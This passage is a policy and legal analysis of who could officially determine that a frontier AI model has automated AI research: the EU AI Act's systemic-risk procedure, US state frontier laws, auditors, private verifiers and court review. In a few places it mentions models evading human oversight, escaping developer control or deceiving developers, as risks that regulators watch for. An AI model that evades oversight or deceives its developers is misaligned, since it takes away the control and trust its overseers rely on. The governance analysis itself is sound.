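Unlike CAISI, the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, has a legal right to companies' records. Under the EU's AI Act, it can classify a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) as posing "systemic risk", demand documents about it and fine a company that refuses to provide them. No other public body has as full a legal procedure for classifying frontier models. But the procedure covers only systemic risk, which means roughly that a model is powerful or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act contains no threshold for AI research automation, so the Commission could classify a model without considering how much research it does.

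### From computing power to a classification

*Article 51* places a model in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second would reach that total in about 29 days (10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds). A hundred thousand chips would take less than three days. A frontier developer can therefore pass the threshold early in training. Two of its models can both be far above the threshold even if only one could replace a researcher.

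The standard in the definition also rises as the most advanced models improve. If every leading model learned to do the work of a research team, the class would contain much the same models as before. OpenAI and Anthropic fix their research thresholds in advance, so people learn something new when a model crosses one.

Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can know early because they allocate computing power before training starts, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. With its notice, a developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the developer is told of the decision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission rejects it,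 the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so a developer can't postpone them by prolonging the argument.

Those duties include testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and guarding against theft.

The Commission has to justify designating a model that falls below the compute threshold. It can designate the model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission would learn little from most of them about a model that only does research inside a company.

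| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it would show about an internal research model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model | Its size |
| Quality or size of the training data | Little |
| Computing power used in training | A rough guide to its ability |
| Kinds of input and output | Little |
| Test results, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | Possibly a great deal |
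| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Nothing, since it has no customers |
| Number of registered end users | Nothing, for the same reason |

The European Commission writes in its answers to questions about AI agents that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. A model that ran a laboratory's experiments unaided would be a strong candidate on that criterion alone.

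A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. OpenAI would release two newer models in that time at its recent pace of one Astra release every ten weeks. The delay mostly inconveniences the developer, which has to keep up its precautions for an older model.

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of any such designation or of any qualified alert. The panel might have sent an alert without the public knowing, because its publication rules cover opinions and recommendations but do not mention alerts.

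### Sixty experts

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's 60 members serve renewable two-year terms and have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. They include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, according to the Commission. The panel has not published any finding from that meeting on whether a particular company had automated its research.

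*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of EU member states, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Up to 12 members can come from elsewhere, and 11 current members do. The rule spreads influence among European countries, but it limits recruitment from Britain and the United States, where many of the people who know frontier laboratories live.

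Members cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish and update a declaration of interests. The regulation does not expressly ban shareholdings, and it does not clearly cover a member whose organisation has a contract with a developer. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to assess OpenAI's safeguards. The Commission provides the panel's secretariat, which would have to decide whether he should recuse himself from an alert about OpenAI.

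A company might also claim that some members had already made up their minds. El Cronista's *UN* reports that Moës and another member, Adam Gleave, attributed the absence of a major AI catastrophe either to chance or to the models' very specific objectives. But it would be hard to find 60 experts on AI risk with no public opinions about it.

An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60. *Article 90* lets the panel send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This is a much lower standard of proof than OpenAI's "causing" or even Anthropic's "plausible" with its test of pace, and it doesn't require members to have measured a crossing.

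The panel has more trouble getting evidence. A member in charge of a task can ask for a company's documents if at least 20 members agree, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can refuse. Only that member and the appointed contributors, normally two, may see what the company sends, so the other members might have to vote on an alert without reading the evidence behind it. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they would work unpaid on an alert that the panel starts on its own.

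### Loss of control and companies' own tiers

The Code of Practice deals with research automation more directly. It is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as one possible source of that risk. It also includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying systemic risks.

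Signatories define their own tiers for each systemic risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A company can therefore reuse its existing research thresholds in its European paperwork. Signatories then report their assessments to the AI Office. Two companies can still use very different tiers, but a regulator will have both sets in writing and can ask how each company applied them.

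This could let the Commission review companies' self-certifications. It could ask OpenAI why it classified GPT-6.2 Sol as below High, or ask Anthropic for the forecasts the company removed from METR's public report. No outside assessor can compel either company to provide this information.

However, the European Union noted in its July 2026 amendments to the Act that codes like this one have "limited legal effect" and do not give signatories a presumption that they comply. Developers can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but they then have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. A developer that broke a promise in the code would not automatically break the law, but the Commission would have a good reason to investigate.

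### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

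The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information, supplying false information or refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. That is probably enough to make a company answer a request for usage logs, but one that expected automated research to put it far ahead of its rivals might consider the fine worth paying.

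The Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs that models are evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR also assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, so the regulator and the companies rely on some of the same people. Confidentiality terms might prevent METR from telling the Commission what it saw at a company, in which case the Commission would have to demand the same records itself.

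### Whether the Act covers internal models

The Act's duties for model developers generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market. A company's own model is exempt if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But according to *Recital 97*, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also excludes them from the exemption. These two texts are the best argument that the Act covers a powerful model used only for research.

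The argument has gaps. A model that staff use only in San Francisco may never reach the EU market, in which case the Act would not apply and no exemption would be needed. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. Apollo Research argues, in a summary on its page *All Governances Papers*, that this exclusion covers only the time before any deployment, so the Act could apply once a company releases a system internally. But it concedes that the position of general-purpose models is uncertain.

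Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that keeps a chatbot running for European customers would probably qualify. If the model only designs experiments for next year's chatbot, the company could argue that none of its current products depend on it, and the Commission could reply that the next product would not exist without it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

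The Commission has a stronger position if the company plans to sell the model later. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and the company may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission could therefore know about a future product while the company is still using it internally. A company that keeps a model permanently for its own research could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

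### A suspicion about an internal model

Suppose a former employee tells panel members that a company's unreleased model now does all of the company's AI research without human help. The company has European customers but uses this model only in its own laboratories. The table gives the legal time limit for each step and a guess at how long it would take if everybody cooperated.

| Step | Legal time limit | Assumed time |
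|---|---|---|
| The AI Office considers a request for documents that 20 members support | Two weeks from a complete request | 2 weeks |
| The company supplies the documents | Set by the Commission | 4 weeks |
| The panel writes an alert, and 31 members vote for it | None | 2 weeks |
| The AI Office decides whether to act on the alert | Two weeks from a complete alert | 2 weeks |
| The Commission evaluates the model | None | 8 weeks |
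| The Commission decides on a designation or on measures to reduce the risk | None | 4 weeks |

The whole process takes 22 weeks, and only four of them have firm limits. Even those four can run longer, because the two-week limit does not start until the AI Office has all the additional information it requests. If the model had made the company's progress five times faster, the company would make about two years of progress at its earlier pace during the process (22 × 5 = 110 weeks).

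The panel could save six weeks by sending the alert based on the employee's account, since it needs only a reason to suspect. The Commission could also start an evaluation without waiting for the panel, which would leave 12 weeks. However, the company would probably object first that the Act does not cover its model, and it could take that objection to the EU courts.

A designation might also achieve little. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act already presumes it belongs in the class. An order to withdraw it from the market would have no effect because the model is not for sale. The Commission's most useful power would be to require measures against the risk, such as tighter containment or human review of the agents' work. It is unclear whether these could include a halt to the research.

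The Commission could say in its decision that the model had automated the company's research, and people might reasonably treat this as certification. But it could also base the decision on the model's hacking skills or autonomy, without deciding whether the model had automated research.

### How well the design would work

The panel can begin a case even if the company has declared nothing, which the experts in OpenAI's AGI contract could not do. The Act's rules are also public, unlike the classified method that American agencies use for cyber skills. A company can read the rules before it trains a model, and outsiders can tell if the Commission departs from them.

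However, the panel does not make the final decision. The AI Office can close an alert without acting on it, even if all 60 members voted for it. Requiring the office to publish its reasons for closing an alert, with confidential information removed, would make it harder to dismiss a well-founded one quietly.

The compute threshold will probably become a worse guide to capability if AI research speeds up. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations using only about 1.1 × 10²⁴, and so stay below the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. The Commission can also designate smaller models individually, but only if it knows about them.

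The Commission has less to lose than the US government from a finding against an American laboratory. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has also called for slower development. In September she told the European Parliament that AI companies' chief executives wanted to slow down on self-improving models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). In the same speech, she promised more computing power for Europe and new ways to finance its start-ups, so if a European company ever led the field, the Commission would be judging a business it had helped to build.

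The Commission could make the procedure more relevant to research automation without a new law. The Act lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII, so it could specify the evidence of autonomy it looks for, such as how much of a developer's research a model completes without help. It could then designate models explicitly on the basis of research automation. But it cannot use this power to extend the Act to models that never reach the EU market, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act.

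## Legislatures and presidents as declarers

The European Parliament and the EU's member governments wrote the rules for classifying powerful models and left the Commission to apply them. California, New York and Illinois require large AI companies to publish their thresholds, assess their own models against them, and tell the state about some of the results. President Trump has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements. American politicians have therefore mostly decided who must report and left others to determine whether anyone has crossed a threshold.

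### Five state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, came first, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that these developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same clause (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, follows the same template but adds a mandatory independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

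In September 2026, California passed two more laws. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors with rules on their independence.

| Law | Who assesses a model | Who audits | Who learns the result | Does internal use count? | Can an official overrule the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Nobody has to | The public, at release; the Office of Emergency Services, for internal use | Yes | No stated power; fines for violations |
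| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody has to | The public, at release; an office in the Department of Financial Services, for internal use | Yes | No stated power; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The public, at release and after audits; the state's emergency management agency, for internal use | Yes | No stated power; the attorney general can seek fines |
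| California SB 813 | A designated auditor, if a developer hires one | The same | The state learns the auditor's methods, not its results | No rule | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered auditors, from 2029 | The audited company | No rule | No |

These laws are not about research automation. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that doubles a company's pace of research does none of these things by itself. A company could include a research threshold in its framework because faster progress makes loss of control more likely,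 but omitting one would not obviously break the law.

A laboratory would not have to file an incident report for crossing a research threshold either. Reports are required for a "critical safety incident", which involves actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A laboratory could automate all its research without any such harm or deception.

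All three frontier laws cover internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the same duty in Illinois. But the summaries are confidential, and the developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. State officials could therefore learn of an internal crossing three months late, and the public might never learn of it. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only in San Francisco.

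No official appears to have the power to replace a developer's finding with the state's own. The nearest thing is a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, who can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making misleading statements about it. If the attorney general sued on the grounds that OpenAI should have rated GPT-6.2 Sol as High under its framework, a judge might in effect have to decide the rating. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million. Illinois has the same maximums, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

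SB 53 also does little to stop a developer from rewriting its threshold. The developer only has to publish a material change within 30 days and justify it. If Anthropic changed its acceleration test to require that progress triple rather than double, California could ask for the reasons but could not make Anthropic keep the old test.

New York is best placed to go further. Its Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make and enforce rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the department's new office and share the cost of running it, so the office can pay for expertise without relying on any one company's goodwill.

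### What the auditors would check

In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure that it does, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York ask developers only to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

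How much this would help with a research threshold depends on how the auditor interprets "compliance". An auditor who reads it narrowly might confirm that OpenAI ran its five tests, sent the results to the right committee and published a rating. One who reads it broadly would check whether the rating followed from the evidence, since a company that misapplies its own threshold isn't following its framework. Only the broader audit would come close to certification, and it would require access to usage logs and staff. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and would probably prefer the narrower audit.

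The audits will also start late. The first are due more than 13 months after OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, and the company will probably have released several newer models by then.

California legislators came closer to creating certifiers, but later revised their plan. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive drafts. An early draft would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and decertify those that fell short. Each organisation would have needed a plan for mitigating several dangers, including model autonomy. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. A later draft would have created a state commission instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis,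 auditors could have assessed models against an "advanced safety standard" under that version.

Legislators dropped both the certificates and the commission before the bill became law, though some accounts still describe them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), for example, includes the commission in its summary, but the enacted text printed below doesn't. The enacted law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer does and is later sued, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The organisations can accept payment from the companies they assess if the payment doesn't depend on the result. They report to the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings.

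From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To limit conflicts of interest, auditors cannot audit their own work or assign anyone who had a significant role in the matter at the company during the previous 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law forbids this only while they are working on the audit, so they can accept a job as soon as it ends. Auditors must list any gaps in the evidence they received, but they give their report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

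California now has rules for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to be audited, while Illinois does. The two states' rules could eventually complement each other. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), expects more auditing requirements to follow and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit". No current law clearly requires these auditors to check findings about whether a threshold has been crossed, but a later one could.

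### The White House accord

SB 813's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, said in a statement from his office that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Twenty days after the governor signed the law, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

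None of those three commitments specifies who would determine whether a company had automated its research. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work without asking how much of the research its models do, and the company's own finding would go unchecked. A president could ask an office like Clayton's for an official finding, or assign the job by executive order, as Trump did for cyber skills in June when he told the Treasury and the security agencies to set a threshold. Either way, the president can replace the people who make the finding, so in practice he would control it.

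A declaration about "superintelligence" would also concern a different threshold from research automation. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost everything, but a company could automate its research with models that are excellent at writing code and running experiments and mediocre at much else. If a law or order required precautions only for superintelligence, they would begin after the automated research that produced it, and people would have needed them most during that research.

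### Why elected politicians should decide

The precautions that follow a finding could be drastic. Halting a model's development might cost a company billions of dollars, delay medicines the model would have helped discover, and let a foreign rival catch up. The people harmed by such precautions have a good claim to choose who imposes them and to vote that person out if the decision was wrong, but they cannot vote out METR or a panel of professors.

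Experts also have no special authority over how much risk is tolerable. Under the cost rule applied earlier to Mythos 5.2, the worse a missed crossing is compared with a false alarm, the lower the probability at which a certifier should declare a crossing. Suppose two experts agree that the probability of a crossing is 15%. One thinks a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, so she would declare only above 20%. The other thinks it is nine times as bad, so he would declare above 10%. Only the second would declare a crossing, and further testing of the model would not settle this, because they disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a disaster.

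*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, discusses thresholds in general and argues that policymakers should first state the outcomes they want and then design thresholds to fit them. Choosing those outcomes is an ordinary part of politics.

### Why technical bodies should decide

Legislatures are slow. SB 53 took 265 days from proposal to signature. Nine generations of models would have arrived in that time at the pace in OpenAI's example of its Critical level, which is one generation every four weeks. SB 813 took longer. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records a committee vote in April 2025, more than 16 months before the governor signed the bill. Slowness is a much weaker objection to presidents, who can act in a day.

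Few legislators or presidents could tell from a company's records whether AI had doubled the company's research pace. They would usually have to accept their advisers' judgment. A technical body could assess the records publicly and under its own name, which would make it easier to see when a politician had ignored the evidence.

Politicians also have a stake in the answer. One who needs campaign donations next year may not want to anger some of the richest companies in the country. Bommasani and colleagues describe California as home to many of the leading AI companies, so a finding that halted their work would hurt the state's economy. Technical experts have conflicts of interest too, such as the shareholdings and job offers discussed earlier. Rules on disclosure and recusal can deal with many of those, but they can't remove a governor's concern for jobs in his state.

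A president who opposes the consequences of a declaration may decline to make it. In September 2026, Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by vowing never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Nobody had asked him to rule on a research threshold, so this does not prove that he would deny a clear crossing. But if a law allowed only the president to declare a crossing, and the declaration automatically slowed AI development, a president who had promised not to slow it would have a strong reason to stay silent whatever the evidence showed. The public could not then use his silence to judge whether a company had crossed the threshold.

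Trump's election entitles him to reject a slowdown, but it does not justify withholding the facts from voters. If a president announced that a company had automated its research and that he would not intervene, voters could judge that decision, but if he never made a finding, they might not know there had been a decision. This is a strong reason to assign the finding to someone who will not be blamed for the response.

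### Dean Ball's private verifiers

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, proposed in February 2026 that private organisations should do the checking, under federal oversight. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts from how little anyone knows about what automated research will do. His scenarios range from a cautious one, in which noticeably better models arrive every one or two months, to an extreme one, in which superintelligence follows within a few months to two years of automated research beginning in earnest.

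Ball doubts that officials could write good safety standards under such uncertainty, and thinks they would probably make matters worse. He therefore defends SB 53 and the RAISE Act for letting developers write their own rules. He is more worried that nobody checks whether developers follow those rules, which he compares to making Walmart publish its accounts without anyone auditing them. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February, a campaign group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. Ball takes no position on the accusation, but argues that the public had no trusted institution to resolve it, so people debated it online.

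Ball's verifiers would check developers' safety claims and publish the results. They would also report to the government on how automated research was affecting jobs, competition and national security. He wants private bodies to do this work because governments struggle to hire experts and buy technology, and CAISI's small budget and rapid turnover of directors give his argument some support. He estimates that ordinary financial audits cost less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue on average. At 0.1%, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million a year, five times what CAISI spends.

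The scheme could begin without a new law. An insurer might require a developer to pass verification before covering some of its legal liabilities. But insurance would be a poor safeguard against the worst outcomes. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay for precautions that would prevent only the larger accident.

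Ball identifies several ways his proposal could fail. High costs might keep new companies out of the market, developers might capture the verifiers, the two might lobby together for rules that exclude competitors, or verification might become box-ticking. The last danger is especially serious for research thresholds, because a verifier that only checks whether a company follows its own plan has to accept the threshold in the plan. If OpenAI's progress were four times as fast as before, the verifier could truthfully report that OpenAI had not reached its fivefold threshold, even if most people would want precautions at that speed.

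Federal oversight also has a weakness, because it would put the verifiers under a president who has promised not to slow AI. They would need legal protection for their right to publish. Ball reasonably prefers federal agencies to states because the questions are national, but the states have been more willing to act.

A reader from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, broadly agreed with Ball but added that he and his colleagues thought AI was then speeding up research by less than 50% overall. They expected a dramatic acceleration only around full automation, probably years later but possibly within the year. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was higher, so the 50% figure is already out of date for at least one company. If the rest of the forecast is right, verifiers need to be in place before full automation, because there would be little time to train them afterwards.

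Ball also discloses that he is affiliated with Fathom, which the Senate's analysis names as the source of SB 813, and that he owns a small stake in an AI insurance start-up that could benefit if developers needed verification to get cover. He thought it was probably for the best that legislators had removed thinly drafted audit requirements from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 813 and AB 1405 have since specified some of what he said those drafts left open, such as who qualifies as an auditor and how to protect auditors' independence.

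### Splitting the decision

A legislature could set the threshold in advance and let a technical body decide whether a company has crossed it. For example, a law might require stronger security whenever an independent body estimates at least a 20% probability that AI has doubled a company's pace of progress. If the body accepted the 32% figure for Mythos 5.2, the law would require stronger security, even though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The developer could not avoid this requirement by rewriting the threshold, because it would be set in law.

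The threshold would need to be updated over time, and SB 53 already has a modest procedure for this. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, and the legislature decides. The department has to consider whether a definition is simple, whether companies can apply it before training a model, and whether outsiders can verify it. The limit of 10²⁶ calculations does fairly well on all three, but it does not measure research automation. OpenAI's High level measures something close to research automation, but outsiders can hardly verify it. A legislature that wanted a workable research threshold would have to accept a less simple definition and give the technical body the access it needed to verify whether a model had crossed the threshold.

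Experts could still influence the political part of the decision through their choice of method. Such choices moved METR's estimate for Anthropic from well below a threshold of 2 to well above it. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the body to publish its method before seeing the results, and to report the full range of estimates along with its best one.

Another option is to let an official declare a crossing at once, but have the declaration lapse after, say, 60 days unless the legislature renews it. The precautions would start quickly, and a long slowdown would need the consent of elected representatives. Under American law on national emergencies, by contrast, a president can renew his own declaration every year and veto a resolution from Congress to end it.

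A lapsing declaration protects well against false alarms and abuse of power, but poorly against missed crossings. A divided legislature might let the precautions expire even though no one had concluded that the model was safe. With a new generation of models every four weeks, legislators would also be voting on evidence two generations old. The procedure also never begins if the official refuses to declare.

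A legislature could fix that last problem by letting the technical body's finding start the 60 days. Precautions that are easy to reverse, such as logging and tighter security, would begin automatically, while a halt in development would need a vote. A president who opposed any slowdown could still argue against the halt but could not prevent a vote on it by saying nothing.

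## Secret evidence and appeals to the courts

A company that had to stop developing a model because of a government finding would probably sue. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a court reviewing a finding on research automation. But judges have reviewed official findings that an insurer's failure could endanger the economy, that a purchase of wind farms threatened national security, and that an AI developer was a risk to the military's supply chain. Their rulings give a fair idea of what a government would have to show, how much it could keep secret and how long an appeal would take.

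### MetLife and the financial regulators

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if serious financial distress at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. As with a research automation threshold, officials must judge a danger before it has done any harm, and a finding of danger triggers stricter precautions.

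In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, a large life insurer, by nine votes to one. The dissenter was the voting member appointed for his insurance expertise. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

She gave three main reasons. The council had promised in its guidance to examine both how vulnerable a company was to distress and how much damage its distress would do. With MetLife, it assumed the distress, then denied that it had changed its approach. It also added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating what they would actually lose or showing that the losses would seriously damage the economy. Finally, it refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, although a high enough cost could weaken the company.

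The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case that October but never decided it. After Donald Trump took office, his administration reviewed the council's powers, and the government dropped the appeal in January 2018. In 2019 the council rewrote its guidance to require an estimate of costs and of the likelihood of distress. In 2023, under President Biden, it removed both requirements.

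### What an agency would have to show about a model

Each of Collyer's objections has a counterpart in AI.

| Mistake in MetLife's case | Similar mistake with an AI developer | How an agency could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from its own guidance without admitting it | Promising to count only the acceleration that AI causes, then counting all of it | Apply the published test, or announce a change and explain it |
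| Listing exposures without predicting losses | Listing high benchmark scores without connecting them to the pace of research | Estimate the pace, give a range, and explain how much of it comes from AI |
| Ignoring the cost | Ordering a halt without asking what the delay would do | Compare the halt with milder precautions in writing |

The prediction would be the hardest part. An agency could probably rely on an estimate as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic if it explained why it chose that method over the alternatives. Judges do not require such forecasts to be certain, but they expect to be able to follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

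Regulators can reasonably object that this asks too much. Few people predicted which firms would fail in 2008, and an agency that must first prove a disaster likely may act too late. A low standard of proof in the statute, such as a 20% probability that the threshold has been crossed, would help, because the agency would have to show only that probability. Collyer's ruling also does not bind other judges, because she sat in a trial court and no appeals court endorsed her reasoning.

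### Questions of law and questions of fact

For forty years, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though Congress can still expressly leave a term for an agency to define.

Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact after *Loper Bright*. A judge generally overturns a finding only if the evidence does not reasonably support it or the agency ignored something important. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and research automation fits that description well.

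Suppose a law required precautions once AI had "doubled the rate of progress". A judge would decide, without deferring to the agency, whether "progress" means the capabilities of models or the productivity of researchers, because that is a question of law. The agency would have the advantage in a dispute over whether the rate had increased by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1, which is a question of fact. A developer's lawyers would therefore do better to challenge the wording than the measurements. If the legislature left the phrase as unclear as Anthropic's policy once did, a judge would end up defining the threshold.

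### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The closest AI case concerns what a developer might do to its model, not how much research the model can automate. In early 2026 the Department of War wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. Formal determinations followed on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

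The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little evidence the department had. Its entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it has no access to a model once the department installs it, and that the department tests every replacement. The government then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

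Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What risk does the statute cover? | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
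| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was there enough evidence? | No, and the stated reasons looked like a pretext | Yes, "ample support" |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No, it learned the basis for the designation only after suing | Yes, the department gave prompt notice and a chance to contest it |
| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

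Most of the difference comes from the statutes. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training restrictions into it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" and said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

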